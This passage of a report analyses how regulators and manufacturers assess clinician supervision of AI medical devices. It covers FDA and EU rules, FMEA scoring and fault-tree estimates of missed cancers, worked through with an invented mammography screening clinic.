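- Clinician adjudication asks clinicians to judge outputs from real cases. They know that they are looking for mistakes, so they may find more than they would in routine work.
- A prospective study can follow clinicians who use the device to treat patients, and record what they do when it is wrong.

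The FDA notes that not every device would need a prospective study. That is reasonable for a device whose outputs are easy to assess on their own. But if the safety case depends on a clinician catching errors, shadow deployment and retrospective evaluation would not test its main assumption, no matter how many cases they included. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the FDA does not specify what evidence it would expect at each position on the two axes.

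The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards were stronger. For example, independent clinicians might review samples of real outputs, or other software might supervise the device. Hall Render notes that the FDA recognises it would also have to evaluate the supervising software.

#### What commenters want

Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with competing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device manufacturers, agrees that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive. But it opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier merely because the user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate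 change of medication. The Chamber argues that the consequences axis should reflect every step from output to clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer".

The Chamber's example is sound, because the appointment gives a clinician time to intervene. But the Chamber's wording would let a manufacturer lower a device's rating by naming a qualified reviewer, without evidence of how many errors that reviewer catches. Wrong suggestions misled many of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, even though they were qualified and present.

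The Chamber also complains that manufacturers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis, and report-drafting software illustrates the problem. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft findings from chest x-rays for a radiologist to review. Both received a designation in 2026 that speeds up development and FDA review but does not permit sale. Their drafts could count as information because a radiologist must sign them, but the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking an action, and a radiologist who signs without reading has let the software assign the diagnosis. Mondaq reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre wants formal guidance to follow.

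### Use error under the EU's device law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already applies. Its first annex lists the general safety and performance requirements for every device. The manufacturer must evaluate risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also reduce the risk of use error by reducing risks from the device's ergonomic features and environment "as far as possible", and by considering the knowledge, experience, training and physical condition of the intended users.

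The requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" does not oblige a manufacturer to worsen the overall balance of benefit and risk. For example, the screening company could make readers dismiss each of the tool's marks individually so that they don't overlook any. If this took up time that readers need for unmarked images, the company could justify leaving the feature out.

The regulation is more specific about devices that lay people use. The manufacturer must reduce the risk that users will mishandle the device or, where applicable, misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, the device should let the user verify that it is working as intended and warn them when it has not produced a valid result. For example, an insulin pump could warn its wearer that a sensor has failed. But AI models typically err by producing results that look valid and are wrong, which would not trigger such a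 warning.

Most AI devices also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess devices. The regulation's definition of an incident, which applies after sale, includes use error due to ergonomic features. A missed cancer could qualify if the display hid the image behind the marks. It would be harder to classify as an incident if the display was clear and the radiologist had stopped looking.

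### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. For a medical device, the provider is usually the manufacturer. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must consider the context of use and the knowledge and training it can expect of the organisation using the system. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand.

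Article 14 deals with oversight directly. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
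- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The screening tool easily meets some of these conditions, because a radiologist can ignore any mark. Automation bias is harder to address. A notice on the login screen could make radiologists aware of it, but the Act's wording does not require the provider to show that the notice changes their behaviour. A stop button on the retinal robot would provide a means of intervention, but it would not make effective oversight possible during a movement too fast to interrupt.

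Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. In their paper *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) analysed these duties for healthcare. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. They infer that hospitals need to train staff well before enforcement begins, because clinicians cannot override a system sensibly without knowing how it fails. In an EU study they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

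"Necessary support" could include enough time to read the images, in which case the law would cover excessive daily quotas. A hospital could answer that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources. A limit on reading speed in the instructions for use could help settle the dispute, because deployers must follow those instructions.

EU device law and the AI Act apply together. *MDCG 2025-6*, a non-binding set of questions and answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, explains how. A manufacturer can combine the documents and quality systems that the two laws require, so it need not run a second risk process for AI. Dennstädt and colleagues divide the laws more sharply, placing clinical safety and performance under device law, and transparency, bias and fundamental rights under the AI Act. Human oversight falls under both, since a reader's deference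 to a wrong output is a use problem under device law and an oversight problem under the AI Act.

### When the European duties apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices are not yet in force. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, gave August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

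The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including systems for triaging emergency patients. A manufacturer of emergency triage software therefore needs to determine which route makes its product high-risk before relying on the later date. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in full during the delay, so manufacturers must still address use error and foreseeable misuse. Once the duties begin, the Act will generally apply to devices already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

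In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 9 and 14 would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law.

### Showing that supervision works, or making it possible

Neither system gives the same answer for every device. The table compares the texts on what the manufacturer has to establish about supervision.

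| Text | Binding? | What it requires or recommends | Must the manufacturer show that supervision works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on medical image analysers | Yes | Tests of readers using the device | It must show that readers perform better with the device |
| FDA human factors guidance, 2016 | No | Testing of critical tasks with representative users | Yes, if catching errors is a critical task |
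| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | No | Analysis of user and knowledge tasks, and of the controls | It should explain its controls, and testing may help |
| US exclusion for decision support | Yes | A basis that a professional can review | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Reduction of use error, and clinical evidence for the device | Indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from August 2028 for most AI devices | A design that people can effectively oversee | Disputable |

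The first row matters most for the screening tool. Section 892.2070 of the US device regulations covers software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and it requires test results showing that the device improves readers' performance. The manufacturer therefore has to test people as well as software, which goes beyond making supervision possible.

The rule still doesn't measure how well readers supervise the tool. In the invented clinic, an unaided reader misses 9 of 60 cancers. A reader who always agreed with the tool would miss only 6, despite catching none of the tool's errors. They would also recall all 497 healthy women with false marks, so a test that also counted false alarms might expose the problem. But a tool with few false marks could pass on both measures even if the reader added nothing. The rule establishes whether the reader and tool together do better than the reader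 alone, which is what patients need to know about benefit, but a manufacturer that lists the reader as a risk control needs to know whether the two together do better than the tool alone.

The AI Act may require providers to test whether human oversight works in practice, depending on how Articles 9 and 14 fit together. Article 14 repeatedly refers to what people are able to do, which suggests that the provider only has to supply the means of oversight. However, Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include effective oversight. This could mean testing whether people notice and correct errors in realistic conditions, or only whether they understand the display and can find the override. The word "effectively" favours the stricter reading, but the Act does not set a rate at which people must catch errors or prescribe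 a test to measure it.

Device law partly supports the demanding reading. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs safely under the normal conditions of its intended use. For the screening tool, those conditions include a radiologist, so a notified body could reasonably reject a file that contained only the tool's results on stored images. But it could also accept a comparison of readers with and without the tool, which would have the same limitation as the American test.

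The larger difference is that Article 26 will give European hospitals legal duties of their own. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to analyse what happens when an administrator changes a threshold, but it does not regulate how many scans a hospital expects a radiologist to read. If a European clinic doubled its reading quota after buying the tool, a regulator could ask the clinic whether its readers still had the support they needed. In the United States, the manufacturer would have to anticipate the increase in its risk analysis, and could then do little more than warn the clinic.

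## Failure mode and effects analysis of the supervisor's tasks

A manufacturer that has to analyse what radiologists might do wrong when using its device can start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers developed the method for equipment such as valves, which can stick open, stick shut or leak. A radiologist can fail in many more ways, some of which become more likely when the AI device is working well.

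### Design FMEA, use FMEA and the FDA's risk analysis

Elahi has separate FMEA templates for design, software, manufacturing and use. Each row of a design FMEA describes one way a part of the device can fail. The screening tool's model would have a row for leaving a visible cancer unmarked. The rows of a use FMEA, which Elahi calls a use-misuse FMEA, describe what people do, such as not searching an unmarked image, and the device may be working normally when they do it. If software engineers write the design FMEA and usability specialists write the use FMEA, the same undetected cancer will appear in both, and each team may assume that the other half of the system works.

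The FDA recommends a related document, the use-related risk analysis, for devices whose marketing submissions need test results from users. In the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July town hall on guidance finalized in May, FDA staff describe the analysis as a living document that covers every user task and identifies the critical ones. It draws on FMEA, known use problems and early evaluations with users. The example table that Fiala and Maiorana (2026) presented at the town hall has columns for severity and for whether a task is critical, but none for occurrence or detection. A company can therefore use FMEA to find failures without giving the FDA a score for how often they happen. The FDA also issued a new edition of its broader 2016 human factors guidance in August 2026, but the central framework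 is unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective.

Under the 2022 draft guidance, a new device with critical tasks needed validation testing. The final guidance lets the manufacturer explain instead why new test results are unnecessary, for example because the interface is simple and resembles those of products already on the market. The screening company could make this argument, since boxes drawn on a mammogram are simple and familiar. But the hardest part of supervising the tool is searching the areas without boxes. An analysis of the display would not reveal this difficulty, so the case for testing has to be based on an analysis of the reader's tasks.

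### From reading an image to a list of tasks

The analysis needs a team, because no one person knows all the ways a reading can go wrong. RegDesk, which summarises device regulations, says it helps to include people who have used similar devices as well as design and human factors engineers. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to a clinical process with AI support, emphasises in-house expertise on AI. It also warns that a full analysis of a complex workflow can take a long time.

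The team first divides supervision into tasks. FDA's 2022 draft defined a task as one or more user interactions with a device to achieve a desired result. This definition is risky for the screening tool because a reader can search an unmarked image without interacting with the tool. An analyst who lists only clicks and displays would omit the step that catches cancers the tool missed. *FDA Draft Guidance on Human Factor Studies*, a summary of an FDA draft on drug products, is more useful here because it includes cognitive tasks as well as physical ones. For the screening tool, the reader's tasks are to see the output, search the images, compare the two, decide, and record the decision.

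The next step is to list how each task can fail. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey published in 1986 for industries such as nuclear power, provides a standard list of errors for each type of task. The analyst classifies each task as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication, and then goes through the list for that type. The errors for a check include omitting it, leaving it incomplete, doing it at the wrong time and checking the wrong thing.

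| Task | SHERPA type | Possible failure | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the output | Retrieval | The reader takes a failed analysis for a blank result | The reader searches less carefully when the tool has given no help |
| Search the images | Check | The reader omits the search or stops early | A cancer that the tool left unmarked stays hidden |
| Compare findings with marks | Check | The reader compares only the marked areas | The reader never considers a finding outside them |
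| Decide | Selection | The reader dismisses a correct mark, or drops a finding that the tool did not mark | The woman gets an all-clear although someone or something detected the cancer |
| Record the decision | Communication | The reader enters the result for the wrong woman | The clinic recalls a healthy woman and reassures one with cancer |

Of the two readers described earlier, the complacent one fails at the search task in this table and the biased one at the decision task. However, SHERPA classifies only what a person did, so the team has to work out why.

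In SHERPA, the analyst also identifies any later task at which the person could recover from the error. A reader may notice a wrongly entered result when rereading the record, but one who has not searched an unmarked image has no finding to compare and no reason to doubt the all-clear, so no later task lets them recover.

The analysis next identifies the causes of each failure, because a control that works on one cause may do nothing for another. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article on automated decisions, describes a mammography study in which readers missed abnormalities that the computer had not prompted. Their vigilance had declined, and on ambiguous images they took the absence of prompts as reassurance. The screening tool could require readers to record their own findings before it shows any marks, so that missing marks could not reassure them during the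 search. This would do less about vigilance, since a reader who expects the tool to find everything can quickly enter "nothing seen".

### Two rows for one missed cancer

In a common form of FMEA, the team rates every row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the rows with the highest numbers first. The scores below are invented, but a competent team might well enter them.

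| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The tool misses a cancer | The reader does not search when the tool is silent |
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 4 |
| Detection | 2, because the reader will see it | 8, because nobody checks whether the reader searched |
| Product | 54 | 288 |

The occurrence score in row A is easy to defend. The tool misses 6 cancers in 10,000 screens, or 0.06%, and the scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* runs from less than 0.01% to more than 5%. The detection score of 2, however, conflicts with row B. The team chose it because they expect the reader to find the cancer, but in row B the reader does not search when the tool flags nothing, and the tool flags nothing for every cancer in row A. The 2 is justified only if row B does not happen, yet the team gave row B a higher occurrence score than row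 A.

With a detection score of 7, the product for row A is 9 × 3 × 7 = 189. If the company investigates every row with a product above 100, using the circular score would have excluded the tool's missed cancers.

Even a detection rating of 7 may be too low for row A. On the 2022 paper's scale, the worst rating, 10, applies when more than 20% of failures go undetected. In the two clinical trials with usable counts, clinicians missed 66% and 78% of the model's errors. If the reader in row A missed errors at either rate, the row's detection rating would be 10 and its overall score 270, close to row B's.

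On Elahi's five-point scale, the second-best rank, "high", covers every chance of detection from 10% up to 90%. A reader who catches 40% of the tool's misses would rank "high" on this scale but get the worst possible rank on the other. A team that records only the rank therefore omits the most useful information, the catch rate and the evidence for it.

In row B, the detection score concerns whether anyone notices that the reader has not searched the image. The clinic could improve detection by recording how long each image stays on the screen. This would reveal images that nobody opened, but a reader who looked at an image while thinking about something else would still appear to have searched it.

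The occurrence score in row B depends on whether the team counts every lapse or only lapses on images that show a cancer. If readers fail to search 5% of unmarked screens properly, there are about 472 lapses in 10,000 screens, or 4.7%, which is near the top of the scale. But only 6 of the unmarked screens contain a cancer, so a lapse coincides with a cancer about 0.3 times in 10,000 screens, which is at the very bottom. The team's score of 4 matches neither count. The team has to decide which lapses a row records before it scores anything.

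Broad wording can also lead the team to give a control too much credit. Suppose the company adds the image lock described earlier, and the team lowers row B's occurrence score from 4 to 2. The product of the row's scores falls by half, to 144, even though the lock doesn't prevent readers from opening an image and barely looking at it. If unopened images and barely searched images had separate rows, the team would have to leave the occurrence score for barely searched images unchanged.

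### The objection to multiplying scores

FMEA scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of several scores has no clear meaning. For example, a false mark that delays the reader by a few seconds might score 3 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The product is 54, the same as the original score for a missed cancer.

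Elahi's template shows how the product can mislead a team, because each rank has a numerical range. A step in occurrence represents a tenfold change in frequency. Suppose the screening tool's missed cancers rate 5 for severity and 4 for occurrence, and readers catch 85% of them, which gives a detection rank of 2. The product is 40, and the tool and reader together miss 0.9 cancers in 10,000 screens. The company can afford one of two improvements:

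| Improvement | New product | Cancers that both miss, per 10,000 screens |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a tenth as many cancers | 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 | 0.09 |
| Readers catch 90% of the tool's misses instead of 85% | 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 | 0.6 |

The product favours training the readers, although the better model would leave far fewer cancers undetected.

The example shows that the product can put the team's work in the wrong order. This is a flaw even if, as a defender could argue, the product only sets that order and the discussion matters more than the number. The discussion is still valuable, since it may be the only time a radiologist and a model developer argue about how often readers look at blank images.

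ISO 14971 does not require multiplying the ranks and has no separate detection score. The reader's chance of catching the tool's error is already part of P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises. The company could replace row A's ranks with an estimate. If the tool misses 6 cancers in 10,000 screens and readers miss 60% of those, about 3.6 cancers go undetected by this route. Anyone who disagrees with the estimate can then ask for the source of the 60% figure.

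A company can also rank failures by severity first. Elahi's software template includes a table that combines severity with detection and ignores occurrence. In that table, a failure that could be fatal stays at the highest of three levels unless the chance of detecting it is at least 90%. Claiming that readers catch 80% of the tool's misses instead of 20% would not lower that level, so a team has much less reason to score readers optimistically. The template also has a yes-or-no column for effects on safety. If the answer is yes, the team must still reduce the risk as far as possible, even when the product of the scores is low.

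Severity-first ranking would have kept row A on the company's list. It is less helpful for choosing between a better model and a better display, because rows A and B have the same severity. To make that choice, the company still needs to know how many missed cancers each would prevent.

### Where single rows fall short

The score is circular because the team considers failures one at a time, and neither row describes the tool and the reader failing together. One remedy is to link row A to row B, so that if the team scores the reader as a safeguard in one row, it must use the same evidence about the reader in the other. The team can also add a row for the combined failure, "the tool misses a cancer and the reader does not search", with a detection score of 10 because the clinic has no second reader.

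Pairing device failures with reader failures works for a few obvious combinations. But 20 of each make 400 possible pairs, and a team that tried to discuss them all would soon lose focus. A paired row also doesn't give the probability of the two failures occurring together. Analysts use fault trees to calculate that.

FMEA can also overlook cases in which the device is right but the user is misled. For example, a reader used to the tool's false marks may dismiss a correct one. The design FMEA has no row for this event because the model worked correctly. A use FMEA can include it, as the table of tasks does, but the cause is hundreds of earlier false marks, each of which the design team may have rated a minor nuisance. To link the two analyses, the team needs to list "reader learns to distrust marks" as an effect in the design FMEA's false-mark row.

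Users also change over time, so a score can go out of date. A new reader may search every blank image. After a year without seeing a missed cancer, the same reader may search only half of them, and the 4 in row B would no longer be accurate even though the device had not changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found little discussion of deskilling in the literature and no systematic evaluation of it over time, so a team has little basis for predicting the later score.

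Readers' behavior mostly changes after the device is on sale. FDA staff at the FDA town hall called an FMEA a "living document", as people usually do, but they described updating it as new hazards come to light during design. A team could plan for later updates by dating each score and writing down what would prompt a review, such as six months of routine use or a fall in the time readers spend on unmarked images.

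A change to the model can have the same effect. One example at the town hall was a cleared system for detecting gastrointestinal lesions whose manufacturer changes the algorithm but not the interface. FDA staff put this change in the category with the least paperwork. Yet if the new algorithm misses fewer lesions, users may come to rely on it more and search less. The staff also explained that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not which human factors work it should do. The light paperwork therefore does not justify leaving row B unchanged.

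### Failure modes specific to AI

Several authors have tried to adapt FMEA to AI by adding failures to the existing table. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) recommends rows for declining performance after release, for unusual images on which a model is confident but wrong, and for clinicians who wrongly override recommendations they distrust. It suggests detection scores of 6 to 10 because AI failures are often silent. This range is a useful correction to the score of 2 in row A, although the article gives no source for it.

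His advice on occurrence, which is to treat a model with 94% accuracy as failing about 6% of the time, is less suitable for screening. The screening tool makes 503 errors in 10,000 screens, about 5%, which would put it at the top of the occurrence scale. But only 6 of those errors are missed cancers, and the other 497 are false marks. Combining that occurrence score with the severity of a missed cancer would exaggerate the risk more than eightyfold, so each kind of error needs its own row.

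One of the controls Ranjith proposes is sending low-confidence predictions to a person for review. This would not help with images on which the model is confident but wrong. It could weaken supervision of those images, because readers might conclude that an image without a warning needs less attention.

*Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026), covers the human side more fully. Their university, TU Dresden, describes seven risks in its summary, *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026). The examples in the table apply these risks to the screening clinic.

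| Risk | Example in the screening clinic | Task affected |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted output | The reader takes a blank image as proof that there is no cancer | See the output |
| Miscalibrated trust | The reader ignores marks after a run of false ones | Decide |
| Automation bias | The reader drops a suspicion because the tool did not mark the area | Decide |
| Deskilling | After a year with the tool, the reader finds fewer unmarked cancers | Search |
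| Technostress | The reader finds the new system tiring and cuts the search short | Search |
| Indication creep | The clinic uses the tool for women with a lump, although the company tested it only for routine screening | None of the five |
| System changes and operating modes | An administrator has raised the threshold, and the reader believes the tool is still on its sensitive setting | See the output |

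Indication creep is the most useful addition for a team that has already done a task analysis. The clinic decides which women's images go to the tool before the reader starts work, so a list of the reader's tasks would not include that decision. The mode error in the last row is also easy to miss, because the reader may perform all five tasks correctly and still misjudge what a blank image means.

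The categories probably work best as prompts for the column of causes rather than as separate rows, and the failures themselves can come from SHERPA's list. Deskilling and technostress are causes of an incomplete search, and a team that entered them as separate failures could count the same missed cancer several times. Excessive trust also overlaps with automation bias.

TU Dresden reports that the researchers based the guide on existing standards, regulatory guidelines, the scientific literature and discussions with experts. Their recommendations include defining which tasks belong to people and which to the system, and providing a safe fallback in case the system fails. They plan to test the recommendations in pilot applications, but there is no evidence yet that using the seven categories helps a team find more failures.

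### Findings outside the model's assigned task

An AI device can also omit a dangerous finding because nobody asked about it. The experiment by Shin described earlier, in which each case paired a lung nodule with a second, life-threatening finding, is useful for FMEA because it separates this failure from ordinary lack of ability. Each model received the same case with a narrow instruction and with an open one, and Shin counted an omission only if the model had reported the second finding when asked openly:

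gap = share reported with the open instruction − share reported with the narrow instruction

When told to report only the nodule, none of the four models mentioned the dangerous second finding in any of the 64 cases. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models completed it but omitted the second finding in 69% to 75% of the cases. A manufacturer that tested only the quality of the requested work would have passed these models.

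Newer models did not consistently do better. With narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of the cases, while GPT-5 never did in its valid responses. Many of GPT-5's responses were empty, which left only nine pairs of answers for the work-up request. Even so, the difference between the models suggests that a company should score this row again if it replaces the language model in its product.

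The detection score for the row should not assume that the person who asked the question will notice what the answer leaves out. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when the question was whether the patient had melanoma. A clinician who asks a model only about a nodule may be thinking only about the nodule, and would then be less likely to notice that the answer omits something else.

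The evidence has clear limits. Two language models judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin, the sole author. A companion experiment used chest images instead of text, but the images had stars and discs pasted onto them, and two of the 12 source pictures were not x-rays. The study supports adding the failure to the list but cannot be used to set an occurrence score for an authorised device.

The screening tool takes no instructions, so it can't narrow its answer in this way, but its task is narrow. If it marks only suspicious breast tissue, it will always leave an enlarged lymph node at the edge of the image unmarked, even though the node could be a sign of lymphoma. A reader who takes the unmarked image as an all-clear makes the same mistake as in row B. A model that finds more breast cancers would not help, so the controls have to include a warning to the reader about what the tool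 does not look for, or widen its task.

For devices that do take instructions, Shin tested a second model that reviewed each case for omissions. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases. In 24 other cases with no second finding, it raised three false alerts, a rate of 12.5%. If one scan in 100 contained such a finding, the second model would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one, assuming it still caught every finding. The company would then have to add the risk that clinicians stop reading the alerts to its use FMEA.

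## Fault trees and the probability that both device and supervisor fail

An FMEA table can show that the tool and the reader might both fail on the same woman, but not how often. Fault tree analysis (FTA) can provide that figure, but the calculation is easy to get wrong because the obvious approach is to multiply two error rates from separate tests.

### Building the tree

The event at the top of the tree (the top event) has to be specific enough for its occurrences to be counted. "A woman with breast cancer receives an all-clear", which has probability P1, is a better top event than "harm from breast cancer", which would mix the clinic's errors with the growth of the tumour.

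Each branch ends in a basic event, which the analyst does not divide any further. A simple tree for the screening tool looks like this:

- A woman with breast cancer receives an all-clear if either of these happens (OR gate):
  - The tool and the reader both miss the cancer (AND gate):
    - the tool leaves it unmarked;
    - the reader does not find it, because they never open the image, search too little, look at the tumour without recognising it, or drop a suspicion that no mark supports (OR gate).
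  - The reader overrules the tool (AND gate):
    - the tool marks the cancer;
    - the reader dismisses the mark.

A full tree would also have a branch for clerical errors, such as a result entered in the wrong woman's record. The calculations below leave out this branch.

Next, the analyst looks for the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event makes the combination insufficient. "The tool leaves the cancer unmarked" and "the reader never opens the image" form one minimal cut set. Pairing the first event with each of the other three reasons for not finding the cancer gives three more.

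In the second branch, unlike the first, the cut set has a single event, the reader's dismissal of a correct mark. The tool must first have made the mark, but that is the tool working correctly, and analysts usually leave successes out of cut sets. One wrong decision therefore turns a detected cancer into an all-clear. The tool helps the reader notice a tumour, but nobody checks the reader's judgement of it. A clinic with two readers would have a pair of events in this branch too.

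A common cause is one event that triggers several others in the same cut set. Suppose 2% of the cancers are on images so blurred that neither the tool nor the reader could see them. Among 60 cancers, blurring alone would then cause 1.2 misses, however good the tool and reader were on clear images. The blurred image should appear in the tree as a separate event directly under the top event. If an analyst included blur only in the two separate miss rates, the analysis would treat the misses it causes as independent.

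### Multiplying two separate error rates

An analyst might enter the tool's miss rate of 10% and the unaided reader's 15% under the AND gate and multiply:

60 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.9 missed cancers

On Elahi's frequency scale, 0.9 in 10,000 screens is "occasional", one band below "probable", the rating for the tool alone. The company would have lowered its risk estimate by one band without any evidence of how readers behave when they use the tool.

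The AND gate itself does not assume that the errors are independent. That assumption comes in when the analyst multiplies the two rates. The second factor should be m, the share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses, and the second branch needs d, the share of correct marks that the reader dismisses. Written as probabilities, with a vertical bar for "given that", the earlier formula for missed cancers becomes:

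P(missed) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses | tool misses) + P(tool marks) × P(reader dismisses | tool marks)

The table compares the naive calculation with two others that use this formula. All the rates are invented.

| | Naive | Moderate reader | Poor reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of correct marks that the reader dismisses | Left out | 3% | 10% |
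| Cancers that both miss | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Cancers that the tool marks and the reader dismisses | 0 | 1.62 | 5.4 |
| Total missed, of 60 | 0.9 | 4.62 | 10.8 |

With the moderate reader, the number of cancers the clinic misses is about five times the naive figure. Somewhat more than half of the difference comes from the AND gate and the rest from the omitted branch. The tool is still worth having, because a reader without it would miss 9 cancers. With the poor reader, the clinic misses more cancers than it would without the tool, and more than the 6 it would miss by always following the tool.

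### What each term needs as evidence

The probability that the tool marks a cancer is 1 minus the probability that it misses one, so the formula has three terms to estimate. Analysts may be tempted to replace each term with a quantity that is easier to obtain.

| Term | Evidence it needs | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| P(tool misses) | The released version's results on proven cancers, including some that screening missed | Its results on cancers that readers had already found |
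| P(reader misses \| tool misses) | Intended readers using the tool on images where it really failed | The reader's miss rate without the tool |
| P(reader dismisses \| tool marks) | Intended readers using the tool on correctly marked cancers, among a realistic number of false marks | Zero, because a reader who sees a mark will surely act on it |

The first substitute can make a large difference. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study of an older mammography tool. The tool correctly marked 36 of 40 cancers that routine screening had found, but only 9 of 20 that screening had missed. A company that tested it only on the first group would have reported a miss rate of 10%, but the rate in the second group was 55%.

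The second term is the hardest to measure because the relevant cases are rare. At 6 tool misses in 10,000 screens, a company would need about 167,000 ordinary screens to collect 100 of them, so it will almost certainly use a test set with extra cancers instead. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) accept in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* that trials need such sets to stay reasonably short, but warn that the high proportion of cancers may change how readers perform.

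### When the same cancers are hard for both

The tool and the reader can miss the same tumour even if neither influences the other, because some tumours are faint or hidden by dense tissue and so are hard for both to detect. Suppose that 10 of the 60 cancers are hard to detect for these reasons, and that the reader does not see the tool's output.

| | Cancers | Tool misses | Reader misses | Both miss |
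|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 2% (1) | 6% (3) | 50 × 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.06 |
| Hard | 10 | 50% (5) | 60% (6) | 10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 3 |
| All | 60 | 10% (6) | 15% (9) | 3.06 |

The overall miss rates are still 10% for the tool and 15% for the reader, and the analyst treats their errors as independent within each group. But 3.06 cancers are missed by both, rather than the 0.9 expected from multiplying the overall rates, because five of the tool's six misses are hard cancers, which the reader also misses more often. The reader therefore misses 51% of the cancers that the tool missed, even though the calculation assumes no automation bias or complacency.

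Strigini and colleagues, who work on the reliability of computer systems, express this effect as a covariance. The covariance is positive when the cases that are harder than average for one are also harder than average for the other:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

In the invented figures, the product (0.015) and the covariance (0.036) add up to 0.051, or 3.06 of 60 cancers. The covariance can also be negative. A tool that was especially good at finding the tumours people overlook could be very useful even if it did worse than other tools on the rest, but a company that compared tools only by average miss rate might reject it.

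The older mammography data suggest that the covariance is positive. Fifty readers each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the tool. The tool correctly marked 82% of the 45 easier cancers but only 27% of the 15 difficult ones. Readers also did far worse on the difficult cancers, but this is partly by definition, since their own errors defined the group. The evidence for a positive covariance is therefore mainly the tool's worse performance on those cancers.

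The 44 less skilled readers missed 10% of the easier cancers, 71% of the difficult ones and 25% overall. If their errors and the tool's were independent within each difficulty group, the readers would miss roughly 45% of the cancers that the tool missed. The test set had an unusually large share of difficult cancers, so neither the 25% nor the 45% applies directly to a screening clinic, but the gap between them shows how much an overall miss rate can understate the chance that a reader also misses a cancer the tool missed.

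### Noticing a tumour and judging it

Strigini and colleagues considered two ways of working with such a tool. In the first, which they call "parallel detection", the reader examines the mammogram alone, then looks at the tool's marks and reconsiders. A tumour goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the tool overlook it. The reader must then decide, without the tool's help, whether what they have noticed is cancer.

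This limits the benefit of the tool even when the errors are independent. Suppose that 6 of the reader's 9 misses are tumours they never noticed and 3 are tumours they noticed but judged harmless. The tool fails to mark a tenth of the first 6, so 0.6 still go unnoticed. The reader misjudges the tumours they notice at the same rate as before, 3 in 54, which adds 3.3 misses among the remaining 59.4. The clinic therefore misses 3.9 cancers, more than four times the naive figure, because the naive calculation assumes that a mark could prevent any of the reader's errors.

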